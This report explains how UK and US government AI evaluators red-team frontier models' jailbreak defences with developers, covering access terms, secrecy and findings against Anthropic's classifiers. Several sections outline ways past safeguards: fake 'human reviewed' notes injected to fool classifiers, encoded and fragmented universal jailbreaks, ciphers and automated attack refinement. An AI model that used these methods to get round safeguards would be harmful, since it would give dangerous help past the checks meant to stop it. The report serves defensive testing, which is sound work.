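# How government AI evaluators help developers strengthen jailbreak defences, security and incident response

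## Who the government evaluators are and what they test

By May 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the model's developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us."

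AISI is one of several public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the two often work together. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. These bodies are best known for measuring what the models can do. AISI and CAISI also attack the models' defences, with the developers' permission, and help the developers fix the weaknesses they find.

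### The two institutes and their powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the government gave it its current name in February 2025. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024, according to its own progress reports. Two years later, the New York Times reported a total staff of roughly 100, who came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior ranks earn at most £145,000 a year, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join.

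The American body also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation, but its core work of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026).

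In the autumn of 2026, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed President Trump's order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This report uses the older abbreviation because most of the center's work with developers on safeguards predates the change.

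AISI has far more funding than CAISI. The New York Times put AISI's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million) and CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, CAISI's annual budget is about one-eighth of AISI's. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, so the £360 million probably covers several years.

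CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, held the post for four days in the spring of 2026. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

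The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This seems to apply to its reports on how particular models perform, which Congress began asking about in August. NIST has kept publishing guidance. For example, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft advice on measuring how much a model helps its user, and a NIST news list includes a document on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

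Neither institute can block the release of a model. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not yet passed. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird explained in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. An evaluator that finds a serious vulnerability can warn its own government and publish its findings, but it has to persuade the developer to fix the problem, and technical help is the most persuasive thing it can offer.

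### Measuring ability, measuring defences and repairing them

These institutes do three jobs that are easily confused. One is capability testing, which measures what a model can do without safeguards limiting it. In the spring of 2026, for example, AISI gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and found that they could complete it much more quickly. If a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

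Safeguard testing, by contrast, is done with the defences switched on. Testers measure how much work it takes to get dangerous help from the system, in hours, attempts or money. AISI's six hours against ChatGPT is one such result. In another session, which the New York Times described without naming the chatbot, four AISI experts asked a forbidden question in various ways, and the chatbot refused to answer. They then used an automated program to send thousands of prompts, and the chatbot eventually answered.

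The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) says the institute's work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. In the same month, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations, which it had carried out with the AI Security Institute.

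A single test can measure both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, but the model becomes safer only if its developer acts on the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 models on them. To show capability, it reports that the models were generally right about half the time and that the best reached roughly 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves marked as potentially dual-use, which is a result about safeguards.

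The evaluators' jobs depend on each other. A weak safeguard matters little on a model that offers no more information than a school textbook, so capability results help show how strong the safeguards need to be. This report covers repair, and safeguard testing where it leads to repair.

### The layers of a safeguard system

The oldest layer of defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Developers have since added classifiers, which are separate models that detect harmful text. One classifier may check the user's prompt before the main model answers, and another may check the answer as it is generated. Either can stop the exchange.

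The next layer is monitoring, which checks traffic, often after the fact, and flags suspicious messages or accounts. The last layer is enforcement, in which staff or automatic rules act on the flags and restrict or close the account. Developers vary in which layers they use and for which subjects, and the strictest defences usually cover a few areas such as biological weapons.

The layers need constant upkeep. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as updated in July 2026, the company revises its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. It runs a bug bounty that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its classifiers, and it takes reports of jailbreaks from users. Its cyber safeguards restrict searching for software vulnerabilities, but defenders need to do this as much as attackers do, so security professionals can apply for access on some models.

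A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because a serious project, such as building a weapon, involves many questions, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to start again at every step. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

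Some invented numbers help to show why developers stack the layers. Suppose that the prompt classifier, the trained refusals and the answer classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, and that their misses are independent. Then one harmful request in a thousand gets through all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

An attacker who automates attempts can still get through. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 95% for 3,000 attempts. If monitoring leads the developer to close the account after 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Real defences do worse, because wording that fools one layer often fools the next, so the misses are not independent, and because an attacker can open new accounts. Even so, a slow layer like account bans can matter as much as a fast one, and a test that covers only the model's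 refusals can give a misleading picture of the whole system.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, the monitoring or the bans. CAISI has assessed such models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, but their developers can fix far less after release.

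### The voluntary agreements

The institutes can test a system before release, or see how its defences work, only if the developer gives them access. On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes announced an agreement to test models jointly and to share research and access. On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). It also planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the end of the year.

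The agreements remained in place after the change of administration and the renaming to CAISI, and CAISI's work with the same two companies produced the improvements of September 2025. AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, extending an existing partnership, and on 5 May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

On the same day in May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, so five large American developers now had agreements with CAISI, though Meta did not. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

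The public announcement focuses on capabilities and national security, and NIST refers to "driving voluntary product improvements", which implies that developers have no duty to fix anything. Microsoft was more specific about safeguards. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, listed assessing them among the aims, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

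The June executive order, number 14409, set up another voluntary scheme, in which developers give the government certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order concentrates on cyber capabilities and gives the director of the National Security Agency the final say on which models count, based on a classified standard, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration had completed the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, which made it hard for outsiders to tell how it would fit with CAISI's own agreements.

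Under a separate White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which cites Reuters. CAISI's agreements appear to continue alongside these newer schemes. Its official page under the new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks.

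## Agreeing on access, secrecy and working terms

After agreeing to cooperate, a government evaluator and a developer still have to decide, before testing starts, what the testers may see and switch off, how long they have, how often they talk to the developer's engineers, who may publish the results and how to protect each other's secrets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its needs in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025. It wanted a version of the model without refusals, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, regular talks with the developer's own evaluators, enough time, and guarantees that the developer would not log the tests.

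By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were providing much of this. Beyond what AISI had listed, Anthropic shared live scores from its classifiers, and OpenAI shared the reasoning of its monitoring models. Neither company mentioned letting the institutes train its models further.

### What each kind of access is for

Security researchers distinguish three depths of access, which *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines for AI models. Black-box testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box testers also see some of the internals, and white-box testers see everything, including the weights and the training data. Government work on safeguards is mostly grey-box. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) uses that term for the access OpenAI gave AISI to GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026.

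Developers can let testers attack a safeguard before it goes live. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to catch jailbreaks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early testing lets engineers fix faults before anyone exploits them and redesign the system without disrupting customers. The finished version may differ from the prototype, though, so a good early result doesn't show how well the released product will resist attacks.

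Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could examine single parts of the system, and built custom configurations in response to AISI's results, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testing parts separately matters because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If the prompt classifier blocks everything the testers send, they learn nothing about the answer classifier behind it.

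**Helpful-only models** answer any request, including harmful ones, so testers can compare their answers with those of a jailbroken model. Some jailbreaks get past the refusals but make the model worse at the task, and a confused answer may be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI made a similar comparison for a jailbreak that its own automated search had found, using the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline. With blocking switched off, the jailbreak barely reduced the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks, from 83.6% to 83.0%.

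**Design documents and known weaknesses.** Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, its safeguards reports and the vulnerabilities it had already documented with the government teams. This information helped the teams choose where to attack, and knowing the documented vulnerabilities should also save them from rediscovering problems the company is already fixing. However, testers may concentrate on the parts of the system that already worry the company's staff and overlook the rest.

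Testers need to know what the safeguards are supposed to block before they can call an answer a failure. This is hard to guess in dual-use fields such as biology and computer security. Anthropic's policy material included specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI gave AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse in 2025 and the exact policy wording for GPT-5.6. Testers who have the policy text can also look for dangerous requests it fails to cover.

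**Classifier scores.** An ordinary user learns only whether the system blocked a message. Many classifiers calculate a score for each message and block anything above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and three versions of an attack score 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, a user would see three identical refusals, but a tester with access to the scores would see that the changes were working and keep going in the same direction. Anthropic gave the government testers its classifiers' scores. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI live feedback on the labels that its classifiers assigned, which is probably less informative than a score but more informative than a refusal.

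OpenAI's defences include a monitor model that reasons in text about whether content breaks the rules. A tester can read this reasoning to find out why an attack failed or succeeded. For example, the monitor may have missed the harmful part of a message, or identified it but classified it as acceptable, and these faults need different fixes.

OpenAI disabled account bans for AISI's 2025 tests because testers send many harmful requests, and bans would have closed their accounts before they learned much about the other defences. The monitoring could still raise flags, which give some idea of whether a real attacker would have been banned.

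The table compares what the companies reported providing. The Anthropic column covers both institutes, while the OpenAI columns cover AISI's safeguard tests. "Not mentioned" doesn't mean the company refused to provide it.

| Type of access | Anthropic, reported September 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
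| Some or all safeguards off | Yes, from none to full | Yes, selected ones | Not mentioned |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Design details | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Known weaknesses | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Policy text | Detailed policy and prohibited requests | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Exact wording |
| Live classifier results | Scores | Not mentioned | Labels |
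| Monitor's reasoning | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Account bans off | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

The list for GPT-5.6 may be shorter only because OpenAI wrote less about the work. It devoted a whole article to the 2025 collaboration but only one paragraph of the system card to AISI's later safeguard tests. Private testers now get much of the same access, which is a clearer change. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026 and received the monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels and a special connection that mirrored the product's behaviour.

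Developers can also take access away. AI companies can limit what private evaluation firms see, or skip their evaluations altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Government testers working under voluntary agreements are in much the same position.

### Deep access against realism

Deep access helps testers find more weaknesses per hour, but it also gives them advantages that a real attacker lacks. OpenAI acknowledged this about the 2025 tests, in which AISI could read the monitor's reasoning, knew details of the design and faced no bans. AISI found some failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching. A figure such as the six hours that AISI needed against ChatGPT is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access the team had.

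The best reason for giving testers these advantages is that attackers have more time and can share what they learn. A government team may have a few weeks, while people who want to break a popular chatbot can work on it for months and pass successful methods to each other. Inside knowledge helps testers make up some of the difference. It also helps them prepare for a leak of the design, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail as soon as an attacker learns how it works.

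Deep access can, however, lead a developer to spend weeks repairing a weakness that no outsider was likely to find, or to tighten a filter so much that it blocks legitimate scientists. A successful attack with deep access is also weaker evidence of public risk than a failed one is of strong defences. If a skilled team can see the defences and still can't break them, an equally skilled outsider would probably fail too, but that outsider might also fail where the team succeeds.

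OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the type of attacker being studied and setting a budget in advance. Too little effort can make a weakness look harmless, and too much can make it look more likely or more severe than it is. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report which safeguards were running, what tools they used and how much time, money or computing they spent. The company has an interest in how the public sees its failures, but the advice is sound and guards against tests that use too little effort as well as those that use too much.

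Testers can keep deep access and still make their tests more realistic. AISI and OpenAI tested the whole product as well as its parts, and considered how many flags an attacker would set off while developing a jailbreak. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. Testers can also take an attack developed with inside help and run it from an ordinary account with every defence on. This shows whether the attack works in public, but not whether an outsider would have thought of it.

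### Meetings and time

From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and the engineers responsible for the safeguards took part. Anthropic kept daily channels open with the institutes during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions. Frequent contact lets engineers ask how an attack works while the testers are still working on it, and lets testers attack the repaired version soon afterwards. It also takes time from people who are usually busy preparing a launch.

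A test tied to one launch can give the company results while it can still delay the release or strengthen the defences, but the company sets the timetable. In its early plan, the AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed one to two weeks for a quick round of automated tests, including checks and reporting. Its deepest assessments of capabilities or safeguards, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks. To save time, AISI wrote and reviewed its methods and a draft report before it received the model. It was also considering doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but did not yet know how similar the two would have to be.

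Continuing work suits safeguards better than single evaluations, because developers keep changing their classifiers after launch and old test results soon stop describing the current system. OpenAI chose not to tie its 2025 work with AISI to a single release. Anthropic found that a lasting collaboration helped outside teams discover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did. Both companies had reason to be positive about their own partnerships, but the explanation is plausible, because a team that already knows a company's policies and past repairs can begin the next round with harder attacks. OpenAI gives the same reason for returning to private red-teamers who have worked on many of its launches.

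The best arrangement probably combines a standing team with an intensive round of testing before each major release. AISI came close to this in its work on GPT-5.6. It reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI committed to further testing after the launch.

### Who may publish what

The working agreements between the institutes and the developers do not appear to be public. NIST has described CAISI's agreements without releasing their text. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published two broader memorandums. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and offers AISI "priority technical access"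 to the company's most advanced models. Both memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding, but they allow for separate binding agreements. Neither specifies the types of access, publication rights or the treatment of findings.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer may edit or veto an institute's report. They also don't know whether a developer has a deadline for fixing a serious weakness, or how long an institute must wait before publishing one that hasn't been fixed.

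More is known about the terms for private testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements. The excerpts generally require OpenAI's written approval before publication, and they treat the contract terms and results from unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows noncommercial research publications based on publicly released versions. OpenAI offers to pay the assessors, but payment never depends on the result. It lists its work with CAISI and AISI separately, so these terms may not apply to them.

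A developer has good reasons to review an evaluator's draft, which might contain a working attack or a commercial secret. But it could also use the review to delay or soften criticism, and readers could not tell because they never see the draft.

Much of the public information about the joint work on safeguards comes from the developers. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) issued only a short statement and directed readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own accounts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report and withheld details that might help attackers. The summary did include the unflattering fact that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round so far.

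The US administration has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about these reports on 30 June 2026, arguing that open findings help later researchers and warn businesses about insecure products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

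The White House has been even more secretive about the testing framework it completed in August. It would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

### Protecting secrets and dangerous findings

A developer takes a security risk when it gives outsiders access to its systems. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, identify seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a task requires, and only for a limited time. Their study covers private evaluators, but a government team faces similar risks. The team may hold a working universal jailbreak and documents explaining why it works, which would make the team an attractive target for foreign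 spies.

In its early account, the AI Security Institute said it divided its staff into groups with different access. Each group had a list of named members, who saw only what their work required. The institute gave each main AI company and each pre-release test its own code name, so that a stray message would reveal less to someone outside the team. It also hired or borrowed specialists to look for weaknesses in its computer systems by attacking them.

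The institutes have secrets too, especially their test questions. If a developer records these questions, it could train a later model on them, perhaps by accident, and that model's results would look better than they should. AISI asked for non-logging guarantees partly to protect the integrity of its tests, and OpenAI offers to retain no data from private assessors who need that arrangement. In safeguard testing, however, engineers can't repair a defence against an attack they haven't seen, so the two sides have to agree which material the testers will share and which they will keep secret.

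Findings that touch on national security are harder to share. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. When AISI wrote its early account, it was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding with national security implications. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share certain classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd. Those assessments cover models' abilities in cyber operations, so the rule may never apply to a jailbreak report. If it did, a developer could keep running a model without knowing about a weakness that the government had found.

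## Finding weaknesses in jailbreak defences

In September 2025 Anthropic described what AISI and CAISI had found when they attacked its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers have also published two papers on how these classifiers work, so outsiders can tell, at least roughly, why the attacks succeeded.

### How the classifiers decide what to block

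A Constitutional Classifier is a language model that Anthropic has trained only to estimate whether a piece of text is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. The name comes from the classifier's "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what Claude may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow Claude to explain high-school chemistry but forbid it to help anyone purify restricted chemicals. The list includes permitted topics so that the classifier does not block everything that mentions chemistry.

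Anthropic uses the rules to generate training data. A helpful-only model writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, and a model invents further attacks. The classifier is trained on these examples and attacks, plus a large pool of harmless text. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples.

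The first version used an input classifier for the user's prompt and an output classifier for Claude's answer. After each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system cut the answer off at the first token *n* for which

P(harmful | tokens 1 to *n*) > θ

where θ is a threshold that Anthropic chooses. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human attackers in their first large test was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version, for chemical weapons only, raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points. It still stopped 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. A claim that a classifier is hard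 to beat therefore means little unless it comes with a refusal rate.

### What AISI and CAISI found

The two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic listed five kinds of finding but didn't say which institute was responsible for each. It described the attacks only in outline and didn't state which assumptions they had broken, so the explanations below are partly inference.

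In the simplest attack, testers added false notes to the text, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it. Some of these notes got the text past the classifier entirely. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The defence depended on the classifier treating the text under inspection only as evidence. But a classifier built from a language model receives its own instructions and the suspicious text together, and it cannot reliably tell whether a note came from Anthropic or an attacker.

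The testers also developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade standard detection methods. It probably worked because the system judged questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains that some disguised answers make sense only alongside the question, but the output classifier received only the answer. Anthropic considered this flaw serious enough to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one exploit.

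Other attacks used ciphers, swapped characters and similar disguises. Anthropic had expected something like this, and Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, using data that included many kinds of altered text. The assumption that a classifier trained on a sample of disguises would recognise the rest proved wrong. Attackers can invent endless codes, and they need only one that Claude can decode and the classifier can't. The classifiers are often smaller than the model they guard, which probably makes this gap harder to close.

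In another group of universal jailbreaks, tailored to Anthropic's defences, the testers split harmful text into fragments and scattered them through a longer, innocent-looking passage. The defences relied on some part of a harmful request looking harmful, but these fragments were harmful only when combined. Cunningham and colleagues call these "reconstruction attacks" because the main model reassembles the fragments after the input classifier has let them through.

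Such tricks make the model's answers less reliable for the attacker, because a model that has to unscramble a question and disguise its answer is more likely to make mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could design a third that reduces accuracy less.

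Finally, the government testers built automated systems that improve attacks step by step. One of these systems turned a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A defence that lets through only an occasional poor answer may therefore still be vulnerable. A human tester might dismiss such an answer as a minor fault, but an automated search can use it as a starting point.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

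A universal jailbreak effectively removes a model's safeguards, so an attacker doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a project. Sharma and colleagues argue that it also gives novices reliable answers that are specific enough to act on, and that reliability matters because novices can't check the chemistry.

Their first large test shows how much difference this makes. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would answer ten prohibited questions. Even the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six, using all of his or her methods combined. Suppose that a project has ten steps and that the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is

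0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time (an invented figure), the chance rises to about 60%. The calculation flatters the defence, because a real attacker can keep trying and some questions are much easier than others. In the same test, the most resistant question yielded to four of the 113 submitted reports and the easiest to more than 30.

Single answers are also hard to score. The researchers had a program compare each answer with those of a helpful-only model, and paid for any that contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. Some participants reworded the question until it was nearly innocent. Others got Claude to write very long answers, which scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they appeared. Requiring one method to work on a whole set of questions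 doesn't solve this problem, but it reduces the effect of lucky successes.

Focusing on universal jailbreaks suits the threat from novices, who need help with everything, better than the threat from experts, who may need help with only one difficult step. In computer security, a single working attack program can do a lot of harm, so Anthropic also looks for "task-specific" jailbreaks in its cyber tests, although it worries less about them than about universal ones.

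### From an unprotected model to a protected one

Anthropic let testers begin with the unprotected model because a team that starts with the finished product may get only refusals. The unprotected model's answers show whether it can do the task and give testers a standard for judging later answers. When Anthropic prepared its cyber tests for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it chose tasks that its earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete. If an attacker then failed, the likely cause was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

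The team can next attack a model with its trained refusals but no classifiers, then add the classifiers and attack again. When an attack stops working after a layer is added, the team knows that layer stopped it and can concentrate on that layer.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of prompts from their human attackers. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a model with trained refusals. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and input and output classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only rate was low, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much that even a fully cooperative model often gave an answer of little use. They had also written the prompts for a system with classifiers, which may make the refusals look weaker than they are. Even so, a team that has beaten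 only the refusals still has to get past the classifiers, which is most of the work.

The last step is to attack the complete product, because good components can still be badly connected. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' first large test appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Investigation showed that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error had allowed as many as 128 more tokens to reach the user.

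### Human experts and automated search

Human testers contribute ideas that a program varying wording at random could take a very long time to find, such as adding a false note about human review that might change a classifier's verdict. Subject experts are also needed to judge whether an answer would help an attacker or merely sounds alarming. AISI brought in cybersecurity experts alongside its jailbreakers when it tested Fable 5.

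Automated attackers can make many attempts and keep going for a long time, as AISI's did in the session the New York Times described. Anthropic also has an automated attacker, which uses a helpful-only Claude model to act as a human red-teamer. It can call the target model up to 400 times per task. If the safeguards block it, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

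Developers also use bug bounties to invite the public to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic values these for the number and variety of reports they produce, but relies more on specialist teams to find subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. A footnote by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that experts find. Participants made hundreds of thousands of queries to one improved version of the classifiers, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every target question in as much detail as an undefended model. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The researchers don't name these experts, though they thank AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system.

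In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published an automated attack that beat even the strongest deployed classifiers. By May, its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

### Government findings on Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic has since applied the same approach to computer security. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. When an exchange is blocked, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most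 of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes a statement from AISI, which had received the final cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short testing period, and that the times should not be used to measure the safeguards' strength.

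The public bug bounty looked much better for Anthropic. By 5 June, about 100,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks. But participants had to complete whole tasks, while AISI's first success involved single answers. They also had no direct programming access for heavily automated attacks, couldn't go back after a block, and were attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. Anthropic concluded that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That fairly describes getting Fable to carry out a long attack from start to finish, but it is harder to reconcile with AISI's success on single questions within hours.

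CAISI's opinion is known only second-hand. After the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports the company's reply that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow, non-universal jailbreak. When Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier, it reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have been applying a different standard from AISI's, but outsiders can't tell without its test results. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

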